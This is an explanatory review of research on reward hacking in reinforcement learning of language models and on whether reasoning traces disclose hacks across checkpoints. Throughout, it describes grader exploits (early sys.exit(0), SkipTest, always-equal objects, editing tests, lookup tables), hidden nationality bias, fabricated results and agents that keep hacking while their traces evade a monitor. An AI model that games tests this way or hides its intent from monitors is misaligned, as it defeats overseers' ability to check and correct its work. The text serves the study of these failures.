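# Changes in verbalized reward hacking across reinforcement learning checkpoints

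## Reward hacking, checkpoints and what counts as a mention

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grading without doing the intended task. It can arise in any reinforcement learning, where a machine tries things and does more of whatever scored well, because the score is only a proxy for what the designers want. Large language models now go through a good deal of this training on mathematics, programming and other work that a computer can grade, and they learn hacks from it.

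Many of these models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought or reasoning trace, sometimes describes the hack in plain words, so a developer who reads it can catch hacking that would not show in the scores alone. Several groups have studied whether this still works late in training by saving copies of a model at successive steps, called checkpoints, and counting how often the traces mention a hack. Mentions rise in some runs, level off in others, fall in others, and are scarce throughout in still others. A fall is hard to interpret because the model may have learned to hack without reasoning about it, or its written reasoning may omit something that still guides its behavior.

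### A program that exits before the tests

An automatic grader for a programming exercise runs the submitted program and then checks its results against a list of tests. In Python, the command `sys.exit(0)` ends the program with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success. A submission that calls it early never reaches the tests, and a grader that relies on the exit code records a pass. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, deliberately left this flaw and two others in a set of competitive programming problems for their paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). The other two let a submission pass by using an object that compares as equal to anything the tests check it against, or a configuration file that changes the test report to "passed".

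Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give a definition that a computer can apply. Each program gets a proxy score, the fraction of tests it passes in the flawed grader used for training, and a gold score from a complete grader not used in training. A program counts as a hack if its proxy score is at least 0.8 and its gold score is below 0.1. The early exit clearly meets this definition, but a program that passes the flawed tests and half of the complete ones does not.

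Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, not the trace. In GRPO, a common method of this kind, the model writes several responses to the same problem. The update then makes the text of above-average responses more probable and the text of below-average ones less probable. If seven of eight responses are honest attempts that fail and the eighth passes by exiting early, the eighth scores 1 against a group average of one eighth. The update therefore makes all of its text more probable, including the exit command and the reasoning before it. The next batch will probably contain more early exits. Hard problems strengthen this effect because honest attempts at them rarely pass.

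*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that reward hacking can increase quickly during training. Its models had already learned to produce some wrong answers that the grader accepted. GRPO training on only 320 sampled responses per run raised the grader's acceptance rate from 69.5% to 99.4% and lowered the share of correct answers from 30.5% to 2.2%. These hacks rose from 56.2% to 97.8% of accepted answers.

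Whether a checkpoint is early or late depends on the run. *SimHack* (2026) dates the onset of hacking to the first training step at which at least half of the sampled responses hack. Beigi and colleagues use a threshold of a quarter in two consecutive evaluations, which their main run reached at about step 164.

This procedure neither requires nor forbids mentioning the exit in the trace. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a grader that scores only final answers gives a valid argument and a fabricated one the same score. Whether the trace mentions the hack therefore depends largely on whether the model needs to work it out in writing. It may need to for a complicated exploit, but probably not for an early exit. In a June 2026 follow-up, *KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*, UK AISI tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude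 Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini on several sets of tasks with known exploits, and found that the models could almost always come up with the exploit without reasoning about it. A model whose earlier training consisted of genuine solutions may also keep writing them in its trace and then submit the exit command anyway. Such a trace is unfaithful because it does not match what the model does.

### The verbalization rate

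The quantity that most bears on the question is the verbalization rate, the share of hacked responses whose trace mentions the hack. At checkpoint *t* it is

P(trace mentions the hack | response is a hack, checkpoint *t*).

It is easy to confuse with the number of mentions per response, which divides by all responses, honest ones included. The two can move in opposite directions, as in this invented example with 1,000 responses at each checkpoint and no mentions outside the hacked ones:

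| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Hacked responses | 100 | 900 |
| Hacked responses that mention the hack | 80 | 180 |
| Mentions per response | 8% | 18% |
| Verbalization rate | 80% | 20% |
| Unmentioned hacks per response | 2% | 72% |

At the later checkpoint, the model hacks nine times as often as at the early one and mentions a far smaller share of its hacks. A chart of mentions per response would wrongly make the model look more open about its hacks. Someone reading traces would miss 20 hacks per 1,000 responses at the early checkpoint and 720 at the later one.

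In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions with a cue in the prompt, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors answer A. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer, and training rewarded the model for following it. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the share of responses that followed the cue rose from about 10% to over 99%, while the verbalization rate rose only from 8% to 11%. Mentions per response, the product of these two rates, therefore rose from under 1% to about 11%. That increase could make the model look much more open about its hacking, but it happened mostly because the model followed the cue more often. Turpin and colleagues instead reported unmentioned hacks per response, which is (1 − verbalization rate) × hack rate and rose from 9% to 88%.

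A monitor is a second model that reads traces or actions and flags suspected hacking. Its recall is the share of hacks it flags, which is different from the verbalization rate. A monitor that reads the submitted code can spot `sys.exit(0)` even when the trace looks innocent, so its recall may be close to 100% where the verbalization rate is 20%. A weak monitor may also miss a mention in a long trace. Because recall doesn't account for false alarms, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, multiply it by the share of negative cases that the monitor correctly leaves unflagged. They use the result to measure monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can infer from the trace what drove the behavior. Late in training, there may be no negative cases left. Once every response followed the cue, Turpin and colleagues could no longer test whether a model that always admitted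 to following it was reporting what it had done or just repeating a phrase.

The denominator of the verbalization rate, the number of hacked responses, can also be unreliable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured a hack rate of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning. At 0.6%, a thousand responses yield six hacks. If 8 of 10 hacked traces mention the hack, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from roughly 49% to 94%, so an apparent fall from an early checkpoint with few hacks may not be real. Honest responses mislabeled as hacks also lower the verbalization rate, because they have no hack to mention. Thaman checked 50 runs that an automatic classifier had flagged as hacks and found that three were not.

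### Detecting a mention

The simplest detector is a list of phrases. *Lie to Me* (2026), which tested whether models acknowledge hints planted in their prompts, searched for patterns such as "professor" followed by "said", "believes" or "suggests", and checked the patterns on runs without hints to limit false positives. Golechha and colleagues plotted a similar keyword count over the steps of their training runs. A phrase list misses mentions worded in ways its author did not foresee. It also counts traces that repeat a hint to reject it, so Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), used a language model as judge instead.

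A judge that reads for meaning still needs instructions on what counts as a mention. Turpin and colleagues told theirs to answer yes only if the response mentioned the cue and used it as a significant part of the reasoning. If the response did its own analysis and then noted that the professor in the cue agreed, the judge was to answer no. If it was unclear whether the model would have given the same answer without the cue, they counted the response as a mention.

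These choices change the measured rate of acknowledgment. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) ran three detectors over the same 10,276 traces, in all of which a model had changed its answer to match a hint. A phrase list found acknowledgments in 74.4% of the traces. Adding a panel of three model judges to review the traces that the list had passed over raised the figure to 82.6%. A stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

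Most of the disagreement was over hints from a professor or other authority, where the phrase list and panel together put the acknowledgment rate at 97.3% and the strict judge put it at 53.9%. In a typical disputed trace, the model notes the professor's suggestion, works through the chemistry and reaches the same answer. The phrase list counts this as an acknowledgment because it contains a listed phrase, while the judge treats it as independent work that mentions the hint. The strict judge also counted some mentions the phrase list would miss, such as a vague remark about the "expected format", which it took as an allusion to an answer leaked in the question's metadata. Young had no human labels, so the figures measure how much the detectors disagree but not which is most accurate.

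Using the same detector on every checkpoint would show the correct direction of change if the detector's bias were constant, but it may not be. Training changes how models write, so a phrase list drawn up at the start may fit later traces badly. Young's panel read only the first 4,000 characters of each trace. If traces grow longer during training, a detector with that limit will find fewer mentions even when the model makes just as many.

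Researchers usually check model judges against human reviewers. Beigi and colleagues had people review 100 examples for each kind of label, and the reviewers agreed with the judges 92% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava's judge matched human annotations in 80% of cases. If a judge mislabels one in five positive cases and one in five negative cases, a true fall from 80% to 20% will appear as a fall from 68% to 32%. Human review is slow and expensive, so audits stay small. Reviewers also see the same text as the judge and know no more about what went on inside the model.

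No detector can determine by itself whether a trace that describes a hack without admitting that it is one should also count as a mention. Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72% of hacking episodes, often one that presented the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. In one such episode, DeepSeek-R1-Zero made up performance figures for a model it had never trained, and wrote in its trace about getting a valid submission in under time constraints. Counting descriptions like this one can produce a very different rate from counting only admissions in the same traces, and the two rates may even move differently over training.

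### Why mentions might fall

Even if the measurement is sound, a drop in the verbalization rate from 80% to 20% may simply mean that the model has moved to different hacks. Suppose that, at every checkpoint, the model mentions hack A in 90% of the traces that use it and hack B in 10% of the traces that use it. If A makes up seven eighths of the hacks early on and one eighth later, the overall rate falls from 80% to 20%, although the rate for each hack hasn't changed. Such shifts do occur. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of their three flaws partway through training, the remaining one soon accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalizing the hacks a detector could catch left models with a high rate of hacks it could not catch. Computing the rate separately for each hack keeps such shifts from distorting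 the result, as long as the researchers know all the hacks.

Training can also discourage mentions unintentionally. The best-studied case is the KL penalty, a term that penalizes the model for moving its word probabilities away from those of a fixed reference model, usually the model as it was before this round of training. Developers include it to keep the text readable and stop the model from drifting too far. But the reference model seldom writes that it is about to exit before the tests, so a trace that includes this statement incurs a larger penalty than one that discusses sorting algorithms. If the hack works equally well after either trace, training should favor the one with the smaller penalty. UK AISI considers this the most likely explanation for the silent hacks in its own runs, ahead of memorization and of reasoning inside the network that doesn't appear in the trace.

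Concealment is a stronger claim. It means that the trace leaves out the hack because training rewarded the omission, or because the model aims to avoid detection. If a developer penalizes every trace that admits to a hack, then of the 100 hacks at the early checkpoint, the 80 with a mention lose reward and the 20 without one keep it, so the updates favor silence even if the model has no notion of a monitor. Hacking that continues after penalties have removed statements of intent from the trace is called obfuscated reward hacking. To conceal a hack intentionally, the model would have to represent the oversight somehow and omit the hack because of it. Some traces do contain reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, which researchers call metagaming. This is weak evidence of an intention to hide, since a model can think about its grader without hiding anything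 from it, and a silent trace looks the same whether training or intent produced it.

A hack can become a reflex even if the model is not penalized for reasoning about it and has no motive to hide it. At first the model reasons its way to the early exit in the trace, and later it produces the exit without those steps because they no longer help to earn reward. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) offers a loose analogy. It trained a small agent, which was not a language model, to visit two corners of a grid in order, and the agent could take "thought" actions on the way. Thoughts made up about 30% of its actions at first and about 15% once it had learned the task. It kept the two thoughts that set off each leg of the trip, so the ones it dropped were presumably unnecessary. The study did not involve reward hacks, and it shows only that reward can reduce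 a simple kind of thinking. In language models, *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) looks for hacks that need little reasoning by cutting the trace short and forcing an early answer. Finding such a hack does not show that its reasoning was compressed, because it may never have needed more.

That last point limits how often compression can be the explanation, because training cannot compress reasoning that the model never did. Showing compression would require early traces that work through the hack and later traces that omit this reasoning while the model continues to use the same hack. UK AISI lists this pattern among the things that people with access to training data should look for, but does not report finding it. Turpin and colleagues' Llama model is not a candidate because it acknowledged the cue in its traces only 8% of the time before reinforcement learning, which left little written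 reasoning about the cue to compress.

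## Disclosure of hints rises early in training and then levels off

Researchers can use a hint test to find out what influenced an answer without looking inside the model. They ask the same question with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer, and a faithful trace would mention the hint. A trace that reaches B without mentioning the professor fails the test.

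Models sample their text partly at random, so a model can give the hinted answer by chance. Researchers therefore draw several responses with the hint and several without it, and compare how often that answer appears. Disclosure rates also depend on whether researchers check the reasoning trace or the final answer. In *Lie to Me*, GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces and in none of its final answers.

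### The g-mean² score

Xiong and colleagues call their monitorability score g-mean². It is the monitor's sensitivity (its recall on hint-following responses) multiplied by its specificity (the share of other responses it leaves unflagged). A monitor that flags 70% of the hint-following responses and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Flagging every response scores 1 × 0 = 0, and deciding by coin flip scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

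The measure comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues, and corrects for answers that match the hint by coincidence. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer in 60 of 100 responses with the hint and in 20 of 100 without it. The hint then caused at least 40 of the 60 answers, so the corrected measure divides the number the monitor flags by 40 instead of 60. If the monitor flags 30 of the 60, its raw sensitivity is 50% and its corrected sensitivity is 75%.

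That figure assumes that all 30 flags fell on answers the hint caused. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, prove that it is only an upper bound. In the worst case, 20 of the flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway, which leaves 10 flags for the 40 that matter, or 25%. If *s* is the raw sensitivity and *R* is the smallest share of hinted answers that the hint must have caused (here 40/60), the bounds are

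max(0, (*s* + *R* − 1)/*R*) ≤ true sensitivity ≤ min(1, *s*/*R*).

The two bounds are equal when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. Otherwise they can move in opposite directions. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe the role of hints in its traces, and on one set of logic problems g-mean² rose by 12.45 points when computed with the upper bound and fell by 6.22 with the lower one. Both versions of the score improved in most of their comparisons, but a higher g-mean² alone does not prove that the monitor catches more of the answers that hints caused.

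### Six data mixtures over 800 steps

According to Xiong and colleagues, two 2025 papers had already reported that monitorability often improved early in ordinary reinforcement learning, then frequently leveled off or declined with longer training. The papers are *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues, and one by Guan and colleagues.

To see how general this was, Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1 model by training it on R1's outputs. Both already wrote long reasoning traces. Each main run lasted 800 steps of GRPO. Training included no hints and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting, not disclosure.

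The hints appeared only in the tests. On multiple-choice questions, the prompt included a citation of a professor, grading code that revealed an answer, or a statement that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. Some open-ended math problems came with an answer supposedly bought on the dark web. The monitor, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, received the hint and the response and judged whether the hint had meaningfully influenced the answer.

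The table shows the changes in g-mean², averaged over both models and over tests in science, code and general knowledge. "Instruction following" means tasks with constraints that a program can check.

| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All domains | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
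| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Math only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Disclosure rose more in the first 300 steps than in the following 500 for every mixture. In the math runs, it later lost about a third of its early gain but still finished 0.07 above its starting point. In the full mixture, it kept rising but slowed from 0.05 per hundred steps to just under 0.02.

Xiong and colleagues' method of computing these gains exaggerates the contrast somewhat. They use the highest score reached in the first 300 steps for the early figure and measure the late figure from that peak. Scores fluctuate between checkpoints, so the highest of several tends to be high partly by chance. This inflates the early gain and makes any later improvement look smaller.

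Repetition may also contribute to the plateau by leaving the narrower runs with less to learn from. At 128 problems per step, a math run goes through its 5,000 problems about 20 times in 800 steps, while a run on the full mixture of 18,600 problems makes fewer than six passes. Changing the data later in training did help. When Xiong and colleagues trained on everything except instruction following for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600, Qwen3-4B reached a peak of 0.639, compared with 0.542 without the second stage. The DeepSeek model reached 0.566, compared with 0.420.

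The models did not reliably become easier to monitor as they got better at the tasks. Across checkpoints, the correlation between capability and g-mean² was positive in some domains and negative in others, and it differed between the two models. Raising the response limit during math training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) slightly improved the DeepSeek model's performance but lowered its average g-mean² from 0.36 to 0.29.

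The early rise is common in these experiments but not universal. Training Qwen3-4B on science slightly lowered its score on science questions and lowered it considerably on code. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on math problems without hints and tested its checkpoints on 1,000 problems with wrong hints added. Among the responses that followed the hint, the share that disclosed it fell as training went on. The results may differ because they started from an ordinary chat model, whereas Xiong and colleagues' models had already learned to write long traces. Their verbalization rate also does not account for false alarms, unlike Xiong and colleagues' score.

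Jia and colleagues prevented the decline without changing the problems or the rewards. In a second run, they let only the tokens of the trace contribute directly to the weight updates. The model was as accurate as in the ordinary run and followed wrong hints about as often, but it kept disclosing them, doing so in about 90% of hint-following responses under a loose criterion. The ordinary update therefore seems to strengthen a route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the trace.

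### Narrower outputs and more attention to the prompt

Xiong and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to narrower output distributions and greater attention to the prompt. Reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the kinds of text that have earned reward, which reduces the average uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy. In most tests, checkpoints with lower entropy had a higher g-mean², with a correlation of about −0.82 for the DeepSeek model on medical questions. They argue that this is because the model settles into fewer reasoning patterns, which a monitor can follow more easily.

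Their runs on problems of different difficulty fit this account. After 400 steps on hard math problems, the DeepSeek model's average g-mean² was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after easy ones. On hard problems the model rarely finds a correct answer, so it gets little reward and its outputs have less chance to narrow.

Attention weights describe how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. When g-mean² was higher, the trace and the answer both attended more to the prompt, and the answer attended less to the trace. If the gains came from greater reliance on written reasoning, one would expect the answer to attend more to the trace.

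Because the hint is in the prompt, a model that attends more closely to the prompt is more likely to mention the hint, whether or not the hint affects its answer. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability", in which the trace mentions the right things but does not determine the answer.

One experiment from the same study complicates this. It tested whether a model's answer changed to match when the conclusion of its trace was rewritten. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with a higher g-mean² generally also depended more on the trace in this test. For the DeepSeek model, the relationship held in math but varied elsewhere. Rewriting the trace is a more direct test of what causes an answer than attention weights are, so greater reliance on the trace may still be part of the explanation for Qwen3-4B. All of these results are correlations across checkpoints, where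 many properties of a model change together.

### Training that rewards following the hint

In the experiments described so far, training did not reward the model for following a wrong hint. When training does reward this, disclosure often stays low. According to Turpin and colleagues, Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way learned to exploit cues systematically but seldom mentioned them.

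The outcome was similar for Turpin and colleagues' own Llama model. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, its undisclosed hacks rose to 88% of responses while its verbalization rate hardly changed. On two other hints, a black square beside the wrong option and a wrong answer that the model had to give before reasoning, undisclosed hacks reached 99%. The model also came to follow three hints that the researchers had left out of reinforcement learning. It followed them 69% of the time, and 63% of its responses were undisclosed hacks.

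The amount of disclosure at the start of reinforcement learning seems to matter a great deal. Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the model on traces that admitted a hint's influence. Its verbalization rate on hints that this fine-tuning had not covered rose from 43% to 94% during the same reinforcement learning. The rate for a copy fine-tuned to ignore hints fell from 4% to 1%.

A simple explanation for this pattern is that GRPO can reinforce only text that the model produces. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 1% of the ordinary Llama model's responses both followed a hint and disclosed it. If responses are independent, more than 90% of groups of eight contain no such response. When a group does contain one, a silent hack in the same group receives the same reward.

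Arditi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do Models Say What They Learn?*, give the same explanation for a preliminary experiment on loan applications. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to approve every Canadian applicant and reject every American one, without stating the rule in the prompt. After about 150 steps, the model followed the rule in 99.5% of held-out cases. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, compared with 42.8% before training, but only to describe the applicant and never as a reason for the decision.

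The traces instead contained ordinary financial arguments that changed with the applicant's nationality. For a 65-year-old Canadian whose expenses slightly exceeded his income, the model called the deficit no major concern and recommended approval. For an American with identical finances, it called the deficit a high risk and recommended rejection.

The reasoning in these traces still affected the decision. Arditi and colleagues took traces that didn't mention nationality, switched the nationality in the prompt and had the model complete the response. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same, so they depended more on the trace than on the nationality now in the prompt. This is less surprising because many traces nearly state the recommendation in their last sentence. When the researchers let the model continue reasoning, 75% of the recommendations stayed the same, and when they deleted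 the second half of the trace, about 37% did.

A trace can therefore omit the real reason for a decision and still help produce that decision, which distinguishes this case from a reflex. The omission also doesn't require any intent to hide the reason, since nothing in training penalized mentioning nationality.

Jia and colleagues obtained a different result with arithmetic problems whose hints were correct 75% of the time. Gemma3-1B learned to follow the hints, including wrong ones, but its traces seldom contained the hinted value. They then changed the hint in the prompt or in the trace and measured which change shifted the answer more. As training went on, changing the prompt increasingly had the larger effect. Gemma3-1B's behavior looks more like a shortcut that bypasses the trace than the loan model's does, but it disclosed little early in training, so there was little disclosure for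 training to compress.

### Differences between a hint and a learned exploit

In both hint tests and reward hacking, the model may reach its answer for a reason it doesn't disclose. But the hint is in the prompt, while a hack learned during training may leave no sign there. Yan and Hewitt (2026) point out in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that a monitor can often pass a hint test by matching words in the trace to the hint. In Xiong and colleagues' setup, the monitor also received the hint separately. A developer looking for an unknown flaw in a grader can't give the monitor a description of that flaw.

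Yan and Hewitt therefore left the prompts unchanged and put the flaw in the reward. In one task, the model was told to keep its response under a word limit but was rewarded for exceeding it. In another, it compared two responses that people had rated equally and was rewarded for preferring the one written by Google's Gemini. In a coding task, it was rewarded for programs that passed some tests but failed at least one. They trained three models on each task, along with matching control models that received the correct reward.

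By the end, the misaligned models hacked in 87% of responses on average, and 5% of the control models' responses met the same definition of hacking. The monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. Its average g-mean² was 0.13, below the 0.25 expected from a coin flip, because it seldom flagged anything.

The traces mostly still covered the task as stated. In the word-limit task, they included reasoning about staying within the limit, but the responses that followed could be three times that long. The monitor did worst on the Gemini task, with scores between 0.01 and 0.04, and using a stronger monitor didn't help, because the traces rarely mentioned which company's model had written a response. The problem also doesn't depend on an instruction that contradicts the reward. When Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt, the average score only changed from 0.21 to 0.19.

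These results limit what we can infer about learned exploits from the early rise in hint disclosure. If models disclose more hints because they attend more to the prompt, that change would do little to make them disclose a preference that exists only in the reward. How hard the hint is to use also matters. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, a trace monitor caught hints that took several steps to work out but missed direct ones. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise concludes that monitoring can detect hacks that need explicit reasoning, but that models do not often state their intent in more direct settings.

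### What a plateau leaves open

The plateau that Xiong and colleagues found is not evidence that a hack was compressed into a reflex, because their training never rewarded the use of a hint and so there was no hint-based hack to compress. Disclosure later rose under instruction-following data, which suggests that the plateau depends on the training data and is not a fixed end point.

Disclosure can still be changing when g-mean² is flat. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.9 scores 0.63, and so does one with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. The second monitor's traces could disclose far more hints, including many that had no effect on the answer.

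The set of problems being scored can also change. Xiong and colleagues skip any problem on which the hint doesn't make the hinted answer more common. As a model improves, it may stop needing hints on easy problems, leaving a larger share of hard ones. Xiong and colleagues found lower scores on harder tests, so the average could level off even if disclosure on each problem were still rising.

The experiment by Jia and colleagues is a better candidate for compression, because their training did reward the hack. They gave Gemma3-4B faulty programs to repair and rewarded it for passing the tests shown in the prompt. The model learned to submit lookup tables, which list the expected output for each visible test instead of computing it. It soon passed nearly all the visible tests, while its pass rate on hidden tests stalled at around 32%.

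According to a language-model judge, disclosure of this hack fell quickly during training. The run had no KL penalty, so a pull toward the original model's wording cannot explain the fall. But a stricter check counted only traces that contained lookup code, and almost no traces in the ordinary run did, even though lookup-table solutions were frequent. The traces instead contained generic remarks about bugs and unhandled inputs. Without early traces in which the model works out the lookup table, the fall in disclosure does not show that the model compressed its reasoning about the hack.

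## Coding agents trained with and without a penalty on stated intent to cheat

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, describes training runs that offer a better test of compression. It first reports two hacks that spread during the training of a frontier model. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues then trained a smaller coding agent twice, once with an ordinary outcome-based reward and once with a penalty whenever a monitor found signs of hacking in the trace. The first agent wrote about its hacks more openly as training went on. The second also kept hacking, but the monitor found almost no sign of it.

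### Two hacks in a frontier training run

The frontier model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time and belonged to the same family as o1 and o3-mini. In its coding tasks, it had to add new functions to existing software, and it earned reward when all the tests passed. It found two hacks that worked almost everywhere. It could call `exit(0)` to exit early, or raise a `SkipTest` exception from outside the testing framework to make the framework skip its tests. Reward quickly reinforced both hacks, and they spread to nearly every training environment.

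GPT-4o checked the model's work for evidence of hacking during training. Both hacks leave a recognizable string in the code, so Baker and colleagues could later count how many instances GPT-4o had caught with and without access to the traces.

| What the monitor read | Recall, `exit(0)` | Recall, `SkipTest` | Recall, both | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
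| Traces, actions and outputs | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision here is the share of flags that were on one of these two hacks. A flag on any other hack counted as a mistake, so both monitors were probably more precise than the table shows.

For `exit(0)`, access to the traces raised recall by 53 percentage points, so in at least about half of these hacks the trace revealed something that the monitor had missed in the code. This gap between the two monitors is more informative about the traces than the 95%, which is not a verbalization rate because the monitor with trace access also read the code.

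In some traces, the model spelled out the hack in full. In one, it wrote that a real solution would be difficult and that exiting would let the tests end cleanly, which was "unnatural" but might pass. Training could later compress this kind of early reasoning.

The frontier run cannot show whether it would have done so, because the developers closed each flaw once they noticed the hack, and the rate of hacking then dropped quickly. The recall figures cover all of training, so they do not show a trend across checkpoints.

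The monitor also flagged rarer hacks that worked only on particular problems. For example, the model decompiled a reference solution left in the environment by mistake, and it replaced a library with a stub so that the tests would pass. The researchers report, anecdotally, that they came across few hacks the monitor had not flagged. Hacks that neither they nor the monitor noticed would not appear in these numbers.

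### An agent that could edit its tests

For the controlled experiments, Baker and colleagues needed a hack that a program could identify reliably. They gave a smaller agent a codebase in which some tests failed, and rewarded it if all of them passed at the end. They instructed it in the prompt not to change the tests or the testing framework, but nothing prevented it from doing so.

To label a solution, the researchers ran the tests as the agent had left them, then undid its changes to the tests and ran them again. A solution counted as cheating if every test passed the first time and any failed the second time. This method misses other exploits, such as writing the expected results directly into the program, so the measured rate is a lower bound. When the researchers inspected solutions, they found that editing the tests was the exploit the agent learned most easily.

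With no penalty on the trace, the cheating rate rose steadily over training. A GPT-4o monitor that read only the traces became better at catching the cheating, and its recall was almost perfect about halfway through training. The monitor itself did not change, so the improvement came from changes in what the agent wrote. Baker and colleagues attribute the improvement to the agent stating its intent in a growing share of hacks.

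The same monitor also filtered solutions. For each problem, the agent sampled solutions until the monitor accepted one, up to a limit of 32. Midway through training, the monitor often rejected all 32 of the unpenalized agent's solutions. If the monitor flags each solution independently and with the same probability, that probability must be about 98% for there to be a 50% chance of 32 rejections in a row.

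Ordinary outcome-based training can make a model state its intent to cheat more often, without directly rewarding such statements. Baker and colleagues point out that once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it will try to skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them. If, for example, 90% of the traces in which the model says it will edit a test end in a pass, compared with 30% of the others, training reinforces those statements even though the grader never reads them.

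If the agent later starts editing the tests whether or not it has said it will, saying so no longer raises the chance that the tests pass. The outcome reward then neither encourages nor discourages the statement, so only something else could remove it, such as a penalty on long traces, a KL penalty or random drift.

The result is evidence against automatic compression, the idea that outcome-based training by itself soon removes reasoning that a hack no longer needs. If that had happened, the monitor's recall should have fallen as test editing became routine. The penalized run strengthens this evidence because it shows that an agent can learn to edit tests without visible reasoning about it. The unpenalized agent therefore kept writing out reasoning that the hack did not strictly require.

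The evidence covers only the steps that Baker and colleagues observed, with one easy exploit. Recall is also a coarse measure. The agent's reasoning about the hack could have shrunk from a paragraph to a sentence without affecting recall, because a single sentence announcing the hack can trigger the monitor just as well.

The labels may also explain part of the early rise in recall. An agent that changes a test because it mistakenly believes the test is wrong can meet the definition of cheating without intending to cheat, so its trace would show no such intent. If these cases made up much of the cheating early in training and little of it later, recall would rise even if agents disclosed deliberate hacks equally often throughout. This would not explain why recall was so high by the middle of training.

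### The monitor's verdict enters the reward

In the second run, the agent earned reward only if all the tests passed and its trace did not trigger the monitor. Early in training, it produced more honest solutions than the unpenalized agent and cheated no more often. About a quarter of the way through, its rate of cheating began to rise quickly.

| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
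| Honest solutions | Fewer throughout training | More throughout training |
| Cheating | Rises steadily to a high rate | Lower overall, but still at a significant rate |
| Recall of the trace monitor | Almost perfect by about halfway | Falls to near zero |
| Cheating among solutions that pass the filter | Still low when the other agent's rises | Rises quickly from about a quarter of the way through |

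This is obfuscated reward hacking, which Baker and colleagues were the first to demonstrate experimentally. They could recognize it only because they had a label for cheating that did not depend on the trace. Without such a label, a developer would see the tests pass and the monitor's flags disappear, and could easily conclude that the penalty had worked.

The last row of the table compares two uses of the same monitor. When the monitor filtered the unpenalized agent's solutions, it kept most cheating out of the accepted ones but often accepted none. Filtering the penalized agent's solutions made almost no difference, because training had already selected for traces that passed the monitor.

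Baker and colleagues note that a developer with a reliable measure of cheating could stop training early and keep the improvement. Since developers usually lack one, they recommend leaving the reasoning trace out of the reward and accepting a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker model or more expensive reasoning. They also caution that editing a test is a simple hack, and that more complicated hacks may be harder to carry out without visible reasoning.

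### Selection without a motive to hide

A penalty on visible intent to cheat favors every hack in which the agent shows no such intent, whatever the reason. Baker and colleagues describe the penalized agent as having learned to hide its intent, but the same result could occur without the agent aiming to hide anything.

The following invented example starts with 1,000 responses and assumes that the monitor flags every hack the trace mentions and nothing else. It also assumes that training multiplies by 11 the odds of each rewarded kind of response relative to each unrewarded kind.

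| | Before training | After training on outcomes only | After training with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 80 | 176 | 440 |
| Honest, fails | 600 | 120 | 300 |
| Hack that the trace mentions | 300 | 660 | 150 |
| Hack that the trace does not mention | 20 | 44 | 110 |
| Verbalization rate | 94% | 94% | 58% |

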